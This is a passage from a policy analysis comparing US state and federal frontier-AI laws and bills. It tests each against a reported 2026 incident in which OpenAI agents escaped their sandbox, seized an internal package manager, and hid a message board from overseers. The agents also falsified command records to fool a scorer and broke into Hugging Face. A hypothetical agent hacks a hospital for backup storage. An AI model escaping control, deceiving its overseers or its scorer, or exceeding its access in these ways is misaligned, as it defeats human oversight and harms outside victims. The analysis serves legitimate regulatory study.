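| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP | The same | The same |
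| Safety framework | The developer writes, publishes and follows it | The same | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $3 million |

The compute threshold is ten times the EU's. The 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so it would subject its developer to the EU's stricter duties but to none under these laws. A developer above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold has lighter duties, such as reporting incidents and publishing basic information about each new model.

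In Illinois the framework must address ten topics, including risk thresholds, review before deployment, security for model weights and incident response, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm says this duty begins in 2028, a year after the law takes effect. None of the states sets a standard that the contents of a framework must meet. In California the framework describes how the developer "approaches" catastrophic risk, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. Developers therefore have a reason to keep their frameworks vague. A company that promises a separate login for every training run risks a fine if it breaks the promise, while a company that promises "appropriate isolation" probably doesn't face that risk.

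Supporters say the light approach is deliberate. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards because they hold much of the expertise, while government bodies check their claims. The aim is to produce evidence for later rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a fair case for a first law, but officials can verify very little if they see only what companies choose to write down.

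A weakness of the rules on internal use is that officials learn what a company has assessed, which may differ from what its agents have done. Large developers in California must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Illinois requires similar summaries, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as confidential. The OpenAI leaders handling the incident of 5 July did not know that their agents had a message board, so even an honest summary from them that week would have omitted it.

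Illinois counts its reporting deadline from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), so a developer cannot easily delay by saying that it is still investigating. California and Illinois both shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, which may make companies more candid but could leave the public unaware of an incident that the state knows about.

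Only Illinois requires an audit. From 2028, an independent firm must examine each large developer's risks and safeguards every year, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that the developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the report and give state officials the full version on request. This improves on the other two laws, but an annual audit would have caught the agents that got online in May and broke into Hugging Face in July only with lucky timing.

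California's fines are small. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum is $1 million (0.2%), compared with $15 million (3%) in the EU. A developer might worry more about being reported by its own employees, because SB 53 protects staff who assess critical safety risks if they blow the whistle (CalMatters, 2025).

### Would the states have heard about the July breach?

In *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, written for the American Enterprise Institute six days after OpenAI announced its part in the breach, Bailey (2026) says the incident would not have triggered reporting under any of the three states' laws. Only California's was in force at the time. Bailey doesn't say which definition excludes the incident, but it is almost certainly the definition of "critical safety incident".

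Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.

The breach injured nobody, which rules out the first and last. A risk is catastrophic only if the model could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also help create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. OpenAI's agents did carry out an unsupervised cyberattack and evade OpenAI's control, so the breach falls outside the definition only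 because the harm was too small.

California's legislators chose this result. A September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that amendments narrowed some kinds of incident to those that result in actual harm. The amended bill therefore excluded most near misses. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

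SB 53 has a fourth trigger, which Bailey does not discuss. It applies, even if nobody is hurt, when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This is narrower than the summary in Secure Privacy's *California SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Act Explained*, which describes the trigger as a model deliberately evading its developer's safety controls.

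The July breach might meet this test. METR found falsified command records that look like deception, although the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer. Hugging Face described decoy activity during the attack, but that deceived the victim rather than the developer. After OpenAI shut down the first message board, agents rebuilt it in folder names. This is not conclusive either, because an agent can work around a barrier without deceiving anyone.

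OpenAI could also reply that the breach took place during a hacking evaluation. That defence seems weak, because the evaluation, ExploitGym, tests a model's hacking skill, not whether it will deceive the company running the test. Hundreds of agents cooperating to take over another company's servers is also at least some evidence of increased catastrophic risk.

Bailey is therefore right about the triggers that depend on harm, but too confident overall. He also wrote a month before OpenAI published its technical report. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act* (2026) says only that it is "unclear" whether the attack was reportable, and this is the better reading. In practice, the uncertainty makes reporting less likely, because the developer is the first to decide whether its own incident counts.

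The answer is probably similar in the other two states, whose core requirements are substantially the same. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* lists any incident that signals a materially increased catastrophic risk among the Illinois triggers. Taken literally, that would easily cover the breach, but it may just be a shorter description of the clause on deception.

### The ASSURE Act

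Bauer-Kahan introduced the ASSURE Act (AB 1) on 7 December 2026 to strengthen SB 53. In *RTFB*, an analysis of the bill's text, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the act as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and actual enforcement.

The bill lowers the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP, the same as the EU's. It also redefines a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. A company that spends that much would have the full duties even if it had no customers, which makes sense if its agents can do harm before it has anything to sell.

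Developers would have to assess catastrophic risk before they use a model internally or release it. The minimum harm that counts as catastrophic would fall from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). This would remove much of the problem of scale. But many widely used products carry a foreseeable risk of one serious injury, so developers might spend their time documenting minor hazards unless the list of dangerous conduct stays narrow.

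AB 1 also treats recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. In *How to govern self-improving AI*, Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026) define this as an AI system proposing, making, evaluating and integrating changes to itself or its successor without human involvement. All of this could happen inside a company, so a check before release would come too late. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calls the concept speculative. A sceptic could still accept a duty to assess the risk, because the assessment might show that the risk is low. SB 27, a separate bill, would go further and let the state limit the pace of AI research.

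The bill would cut the reporting deadline to 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk, and would widen the definition of an incident to include the summer's losses of control. The table shows when reports on the breach would have been due if each event had counted as reportable on the day OpenAI's staff found it.

| What OpenAI's staff found | 24 hours (AB 1) | 72 hours (New York, Illinois) | 15 days (SB 53) |
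|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June: agents in a test were moving through its network | 28 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July: agents had taken over Artifactory | 6 July | 8 July | 20 July |
| 20 July: agents had attacked Hugging Face | 21 July | 23 July | 4 August |

Under either of the shorter deadlines, officials would have heard about both earlier events before the attack on Hugging Face's systems began on 11 July. But those events happened inside OpenAI's network, so the bill should state clearly that developers must report an agent's takeover of their systems even if no one outside the company is harmed.

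OES could also issue emergency orders to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The European Commission has no clear power of this kind over an unreleased model. In July, OES could have kept OpenAI's cybersecurity tests suspended until an outside team had tried to break out of the rebuilt package manager. Once the attack began, an order would probably have come too late, because the agents gained wide control within hours.

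A mistaken order could waste an expensive training run, so the power needs a short time limit and a quick appeal. Even with those limits, the power may deter companies more than the bill's financial penalties, since a developer racing its competitors would probably rather pay a fine than lose weeks of training.

California is well placed to use such a power because it has 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Officials would have far less leverage over a developer with no business in the state, and an order could not recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

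The bill is not yet law, and legislators can begin work on it when they return in January 2027. State attorney general Rob Bonta is a sponsor, and Mowshowitz lists several OpenAI employees among its supporters, though their support doesn't commit OpenAI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 that included a "kill switch" for models, but his administration has now recommended something similar. Newsom is in his final weeks in office, so his successor will probably decide whether to sign the bill. A draft federal law could override parts of it.

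### What evaluators have learned from inside

The state-assigned evaluators in AB 1 would have a voluntary precedent. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

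OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays to publication. A request is weaker than a veto, but an evaluator that hopes to keep its access may find it hard to refuse. Even a short delay could matter if the findings concern a model about to go on sale.

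METR published several assessments of Anthropic that autumn. One, on 20 October, examined the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

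Some of METR's evidence came from examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic will also become less convincing as the models improve.

On 5 November METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It found that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Salvaggio reports that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. In a separate review, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so officials who relied on that report would have underestimated how quickly the models were changing.

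Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That concern may well be genuine, but Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and outsiders had to take METR's word on a central question about the company. A law could let evaluators give the state an unredacted report and publish a shorter one, which would protect trade secrets while still letting officials see the evidence.

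If evaluators had been working inside OpenAI in May, they might have helped prevent the breach of Hugging Face. Each group of staff knew only part of what the agents were doing, and an evaluator with access to every group could have connected their reports. To do that, the evaluator would have needed access to security logs and incident channels, so a law should guarantee that access rather than leave its scope to negotiation.

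### Independence, pay and scarcity

Critics doubt that evaluators can be independent of companies that let them in. *'Evaluators' are supposed to protect humans from AI* (Johnson, 2026) describes evaluators as auditing AI systems on behalf of the companies that make the systems, and Salvaggio notes METR's close ties to the industry. Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's independence, because examiners work for the government and a bank cannot choose or dismiss them, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

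Several of METR's findings were plainly unwelcome to Anthropic, which is good evidence that METR is willing to criticise a company that invites it in. But a company could invite a milder evaluator next time, and METR has acknowledged that it doesn't want to discourage companies from inviting evaluators. AB 1 would ease this pressure by having the state assign the evaluators. The state should also rotate them between companies, because people who share an office for years may become reluctant to criticise each other.

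Money creates a similar problem. METR used free computing credit from OpenAI for its investigation of the July breach, and it is unclear whether Illinois's ban on financial interests covers such a gift. It would be cleaner if each developer paid a fee to the state, which then paid the evaluators. American bank regulators already fund much of their supervision through fees on banks.

California has started to set standards for AI auditors. MLex (2026) reported in August that the legislature had approved SB 813, a framework for independent assessments of AI's safety risks. Governor Newsom's executive order describes newly signed legislation that provides for certifying verification organisations and holds AI auditors to standards of independence, transparency and integrity. Certification can exclude unqualified firms, but it doesn't increase the number of qualified ones.

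The shortage of experts may be harder to fix than the conflicts of interest. The later moves of people who worked on *Trust but Verify* illustrate the shortage. One writer has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OES, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. METR now has staff inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a blind spot at this small nonprofit could affect the oversight of two leading developers. Singer and colleagues conclude that California will need to strengthen its evaluators.

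Supporters of AB 1 can reply that only a handful of developers would need embedded evaluators, and that a small team can cover a lot by sampling records and using AI to search them. METR had to do this at OpenAI, where it relied on one of the models involved in the attack. The state could require evaluators to use a different developer's model for these searches. It could also bar evaluators from joining a company for a year or two after examining it. That would protect their independence but make the job less attractive, so the state would have to offer salaries closer to those at AI companies.

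## California's proposal to limit the pace of AI research

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would limit the share of computing power that the largest AI developers can devote to research, and how soon they can use a new model to help build the next one. State senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026, the same day as the ASSURE Act. Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, sponsor both bills.

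Becker's main concern is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds its own successors. He argues that companies are racing too fast for safety checks to keep up. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar point at the bill's launch, saying companies mostly skip basic safety practices because nobody has the time and no company will risk falling behind. Limiting all the leading companies at once would relieve some of that pressure.

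Some people in the industry already supported slowing down. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposed American laws, including early versions of both limits in SB 27. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, though Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had dissented two days earlier.

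### What the bill would require

The bill applies to "very large frontier developers", which are companies that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over the past 12 months, counting compute and staff pay, and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Becker said this would cover the five labs moving fastest, but Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) notes that he did not name them.

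*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two limits that would start on 1 April 2027. The first would cap the share of a developer's compute that goes to frontier research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. The second would impose a waiting period on every model above 10^25 FLOP, starting when the developer last changed the model's weights. During the wait, the developer may train the model, evaluate it, sell access to it or run it for safety and security. The developer may not use the model to automate frontier research or use its output to materially improve frontier architectures or training processes.

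From July 2027, the state's emergency services office (OES) could also limit the rate of AI progress in other ways, or require developers to spend a minimum share of compute on safety. Mowshowitz thinks these powers could extend to absolute limits on AI capabilities. Focal News reports that OES would review the cap and the wait every quarter. Before using its powers, OES would have to make findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, which summarises Becker's press release.

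Developers would publish monthly reports on their models' capabilities and on how they divide their compute among safety, research and customers. The reports would also include staff surveys, including on how much AI speeds up their work. This information could help officials see when AI begins to do much of the research, which a company's total spending would not show.

Only the attorney general could enforce the bill. A court could order a developer to comply, and each violation could carry a daily penalty of up to $1 million or a percentage of the developer's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. The bill leaves that percentage blank, along with the size of the cap and the length of the wait. It includes no criminal penalties. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, or about 1.8% of revenue. If lawmakers set the percentage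 at 0.1%, the penalty for the same violation could be as high as $20 million a day.

### How the cap would work

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 60 for research and 40 for customers, and lawmakers set the cap at 40%. (These figures are only illustrative.) The company could move 20 units from research to customers:

40 ÷ 100 = 40%

Or it could leave research alone and add 50 units for customers:

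60 ÷ 150 = 40%

The first choice cuts research by a third, and the second doesn't cut it at all. If the bill counts only compute in use, switching off 20 research units would not be enough, because research would still use 40 of the remaining 80 units, or 50%.

The cap would probably have the most effect at the start. Data centres take years to build, so most companies could not add 50 units quickly and would have to move compute away from research. Later, research compute could grow as fast as customer compute. A company that doubled its customer compute from 60 to 120 units could double its research compute from 40 to 80.

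A company with many customers would also have a larger research allowance than a rival that mostly does research. This may be unfair to the rival, but it would give companies a reason to put compute into products that people use instead of self-improvement.

Companies might relabel ordinary research as safety work. To discourage this, *How to pace the US frontier* suggests counting compute as safety compute only if the developer publishes all the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company would then gain little by passing off valuable research as safety work, because its competitors could read it.

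The August proposal's example figures reserve at least 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for safety, which leaves no more than 5% for everything else. Under those figures, the company with 60 units of research would have to cut that to 5 unless it found many more customers.

### How the delay would work

Suppose the wait is 90 days and a company finishes a new model every 60 days. Model A is ready on day 0, B on day 60, C on day 120 and D on day 180.

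| Day | Newest finished model | Newest model allowed to do research |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | B | A |
| 120 | C | A |
| 150 | C | B |
| 180 | D | B |
| 210 | D | C |

The company's researchers are always one or two models behind. The model they use is 90 to 150 days old, whereas without the wait it would be at most 60 days old. Research continues throughout, and the wait's effect depends on how much better the newest model would have been at research.

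The wait has more effect as progress speeds up. If AI helps the company finish a model every 30 days, a 90-day wait keeps its researchers three models behind. Lifland and colleagues like combining the wait with the cap because they expect the cap to slow research immediately, and the wait to be more useful once AI has automated it.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect of a wait using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. In that model, a 60-day wait delays artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, because researchers can keep using an earlier AI model that is only slightly worse. The exact number deserves little trust because nobody has seen AI speed up its own development in this way, but the reason for the small effect is convincing.

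Because the wait would start from the last change to a model's weights, a developer that discovers a safety fault on day 80 and retrains the model to fix it would apparently have to wait another 90 days. To avoid this, the developer might put off the repair or keep using the faulty version for research. Lawmakers could let OES approve small safety changes without restarting the wait.

### Ways around the limits

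Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised the Secure AI Project on it, so their criticisms deserve particular attention. Their main objection concerns smaller models. A developer could avoid the wait by doing its research with a model below 10^25 FLOP. The 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. With half as many parameters and the same data, it would need:

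6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

The proposal would exempt small models that fall below a threshold. Training methods improve so quickly that Lifland and colleagues think a new model below the threshold can probably already outperform the older, larger models that would be allowed after a wait of several months. They also worry that the cap might not cover work with small models, and they recommend removing or revising the exemption. Removing it entirely would subject many minor models to the rules, so a test of how well a model does AI research might work better, although it would take longer to apply.

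The $1 billion test has a similar weakness, because it counts only spending on models above 10^25 FLOP. A company that spent $3 billion on research but only $900 million of it on such models would escape both limits.

Developers could also leave the research to other companies. They can give customers a new model on its first day, and a customer may be a start-up that uses it to study better ways of training AI. The start-up does not have to wait, and its work does not count towards the developer's cap. Lifland and colleagues worry that the developer would then obtain the results, for example by buying the start-up. A rule could bar developers from buying or commissioning research that they could not lawfully do themselves.

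Measuring compute leaves room for manoeuvre too. The bill counts operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them. Imagine a company that divides identical chips equally between research and customers. Measured by the chips' top speed, research takes 50% of its compute. But if the research chips reach 30% of their top speed and the customer chips 45%, research accounts for only 40% of the operations actually performed:

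30 ÷ (30 + 45) = 40%

The company could then meet a 40% cap without moving any chips. Lifland and colleagues point out that a developer with several kinds of chip would have even more freedom, because it could also choose which chips to assign to research. A single measurement method set by OES would remove much of this freedom.

For the first 18 months, officials would have little ability to detect such tricks. The bill requires independent checks of the monthly reports only from 1 October 2028, and OES would have no power to audit developers before then. This is probably the easiest fault to correct. If both bills pass, the state-assigned evaluators in the ASSURE Act could do these checks from the start. They could compare the reports with data centres' existing records of which jobs ran on which chips. To verify compliance with the waiting period, they could pick research tasks at random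 and check which version of a model did the work.

Some of the wording is also vague. During the wait, the bill forbids using a new model's output to materially improve a training process, but a developer that used the model to write training data for the next one could argue that it had improved only the data. Lifland and colleagues think the definition of the wait is good but may need to be more specific before the state can enforce it.

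### SB 27 and the breach of Hugging Face

Neither limit would have directly prevented the breach in July 2026. OpenAI's agents first got online during training and later attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and the bill allows both training and evaluation throughout the wait. A cap might have reduced the number of agents in training, but fewer agents could still have found the hole in the package manager.

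Officials might have learned in June, from a monthly report, that OpenAI had an unusually capable model it did not plan to sell. The report would not necessarily have covered the agents' attempts to reach the internet. After the breach, OES could have required OpenAI to devote more of its compute to safety or to wait longer before using its next model for research. The ASSURE Act's emergency orders would have been more useful for stopping the tests.

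The wait could also help with another danger, which comes from the access to code, training systems and other models that an agent often needs to do research inside a company. If the company must wait 90 days before giving a new model that work, its testers have time to find out how the model behaves with less access. OpenAI's research model worked persistently and cooperated with its own copies, so that time could have been valuable, provided the tests took place in a secure sandbox.

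California is also using existing law. Bonta's office sued OpenAI in November over the breach, alleging that the company failed to secure and monitor its tests adequately. Focal News reports that OpenAI has since acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models gained access to outside networks.

### Objections to slowing down

Some opponents of slowing AI research fear that it would drive away investors. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong a week before Becker introduced SB 27, argues that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment and that a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter", a long period with little funding. In wolajacy's view, progress would then come only from gradual improvements in chips. Markets can lose confidence quickly, but SB 27 would not pause AI. Under its cap, a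 company that wants to do more research has to serve more customers, which is also what investors want. The argument is stronger against SB 11, a separate bill for an outright moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes the legislators' package as including a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

Critics of AI rules often say that such rules protect the leading companies from competition. Mowshowitz expects this objection to SB 27 and replies that the bill restricts only those companies. That is a good answer for start-ups, but a less complete one for competition among the five largest labs, since the lab with the most customers would have the most room for research.

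People inside the companies disagree about the details. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supports both of California's main bills, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hopes that Google will. Roon, the pseudonym of another OpenAI employee, likes some of SB 27's provisions but worries about limiting research to a fraction of compute. An obvious weakness of such a cap is that a company can meet it by increasing its total compute. OES could add an absolute limit on research compute, but would have to keep revising it as chips and methods improved.

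A regulator could also set the limits badly. Mowshowitz says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year ago because he feared officials would implement it poorly or too aggressively. He now supports it because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. Readers who doubt that forecast have less reason to accept that risk. They might still favour the monthly reports, which would help show whether the forecast was right, and delay the limits until the reports gave cause for concern.

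He also says waiting for Congress to act is no longer credible. A federal draft, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but it is not yet law.

Lifland and colleagues worry instead that SB 27 would do too little and come too late. One of them puts the median date for an AI that surpasses human AI researchers at May 2027, and the others put it later that year. Even the bill's start date of 1 April may be optimistic, because California laws normally take effect the following January unless two-thirds of each house pass them as urgent. Lifland and colleagues think the bill might gain a year "quite optimistically". Oscar reports in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* that Swift Centre forecasters saw a 19% chance that deliberate pacing of any kind, including voluntary steps, would cause a delay of a year or more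 in AI able to outperform top human experts.

### Anthropic's voluntary steps

On 30 November, a week before Becker introduced the bill, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. For the speed limit, he suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for AI research. He compared the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

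Anthropic itself will wait 14 days, as an experiment. If a company finished a model every 60 days, a 14-day wait would keep its researchers one model behind for the first 14 days, and they would have the newest model for the other 46. With a 90-day wait, they would never have the newest model. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Amodei wrote in his first essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide that much time.

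Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher. He had compared the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei's first essay proposing to slow from 90 km/h to 50. After the second essay, he thought 85 was a fairer figure. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that AI would need six more generations of Claude models once self-improvement took off. Six 14-day waits would total only 84 days, and even that may overstate the delay, because research continues during each wait.

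Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The estimate is so short because Anthropic's competitors have not paused, and Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research that it can use when pretraining resumes. The extra weeks may still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses them to fix particular security problems.

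Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years. SB 27 is closer to Amodei's position, but it would make the voluntary wait a legal duty that Anthropic could not drop when a competitor moved ahead. Lawmakers could start with 90 days, the upper end of his range, and require independent checks from the first day. A wait as short as Anthropic's would leave researchers using the newest model most of the time.

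## Federal proposals in the United States

Congress has passed no law on the development of frontier AI. The federal government relies on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so an auditor hired at the December deadline may have no common standard to apply for the first month.

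Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the companies' commitments as a path towards self-regulation, but thinks they leave some questions open, including what happens to a company that misses a deadline, since doing so would not break any law.

The government already has more influence over releases in practice than a voluntary accord suggests. In June, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (Roll Call, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release. But no statute sets out what reviewers should look for, how long they may take or how a developer can appeal.

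### Three bills

Three bills now before Congress or in draft would give federal oversight a legal basis. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None of the bills would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require a licence to release an advanced model, with checks done by independent verification organisations rather than government staff. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had earlier praised the idea of truly independent monitors inside AI companies and said legislation was needed to require them at every company.

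The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test each model before the company uses it internally or releases it. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Violations would also carry civil penalties, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

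SAFE would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or limit the inputs to their development, possibly including computing power. CAISI could also require set levels of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. California's SB 27 would write particular limits into law. SAFE leaves the choice of limit to the regulator, which makes it easier to adapt but harder to predict.

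Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Like MONITOR, it relies on independent verification organisations. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the original version in July, but Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version.

The July version sorted developers into three tiers. A developer entered the lowest tier once it had trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Developers were placed in the two higher tiers based on their spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says that every covered developer had to publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. A large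 developer also needed an outside body to certify that it followed its chosen safety framework. Only a very large developer needed a licensed verification organisation to judge whether its safety practices were good enough.

### One model under each bill

Suppose that every provision of these bills is in force in 2029, and a large developer uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model that will manage companies' computer networks. Staff use the model internally for three months before the company starts selling it. That autumn, an agent running on the model breaks into a hospital's servers to get storage space for a backup. The table shows who could step in at each stage and where the revised FRONTIER Act may differ from the July version.

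| Stage | MONITOR | SAFE | FRONTIER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The licence is for release, so the developer needs no approval | CAISI can limit the inputs or the growth in capabilities | No federal standard limits the run; in the July version, Commerce could suspend it over an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Internal use | The developer needs no approval | Government evaluators test the model first | A verification organisation examines the developer's safety practices |
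| Release | The developer must wait for approval | The Commerce Secretary can block the release | The developer can go ahead unless Commerce blocks the model |
| Break-in at the hospital | Commerce can block the model if it finds it dangerous | Commerce can issue an emergency order, and the hospital can seek damages | Commerce can block the model; in the July version, the developer had to report a critical safety incident |

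If the regulator is slow, the bills differ most at release. Suppose it needs six months to study the network model and has so far found nothing wrong. Under MONITOR the model stays off the market during that time, while under FRONTIER the developer can sell it. SAFE falls in between, because the model has to meet federal standards but can be released unless the Secretary acts to stop it. Licensing gives the developer a reason to hand over its evidence quickly, but a shortage of examiners would delay harmless models too.

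A developer seeking a licence also has to satisfy the regulator that its model is safe enough, whereas under FRONTIER the Secretary needs some reason to think a model is dangerous before blocking it. The developer holds most of the information that could provide that reason.

Of the three, only SAFE would have much effect during internal use. An on-site evaluator might learn of a failed containment test the same day, while an outside organisation might not hear of it until its next assessment. SAFE's liability rule would also help the hospital counter the developer's most likely excuse, that nobody had told the agent to break in.

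### The breach of Hugging Face under the bills

MONITOR would have done little to prevent the breach in July 2026, because OpenAI would have needed a licence to sell GPT-5.6 Sol but apparently not to train the research model or run it in tests. After the breach, the regulator could have refused to license OpenAI's next model until the company had repaired its test environment. For a company that depends on selling new models, that threat is worse than most fines. The bill could make this power explicit by letting the regulator base licensing decisions partly on how safely a developer trains and tests its models.

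SAFE would have had a better chance. Its evaluators would have tested the research model before OpenAI's staff began to use it, though this would have been too late for the agents that reached the internet during training in May. A rule on human oversight could also have covered training, for example by requiring a named person to approve the restart of testing on 7 July. The liability rule would have given both Hugging Face and RubyGems a claim against OpenAI.

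The emergency power in SAFE is for models that pose what Jacobs calls "a serious and immediate danger". On 27 June, when agents were moving through OpenAI's own network, the Secretary might not have had enough evidence to use this power. The case for using it was stronger on 5 July, after agents had taken over the package manager. An order that day could have kept the tests suspended and prevented the attack that began on 11 July.

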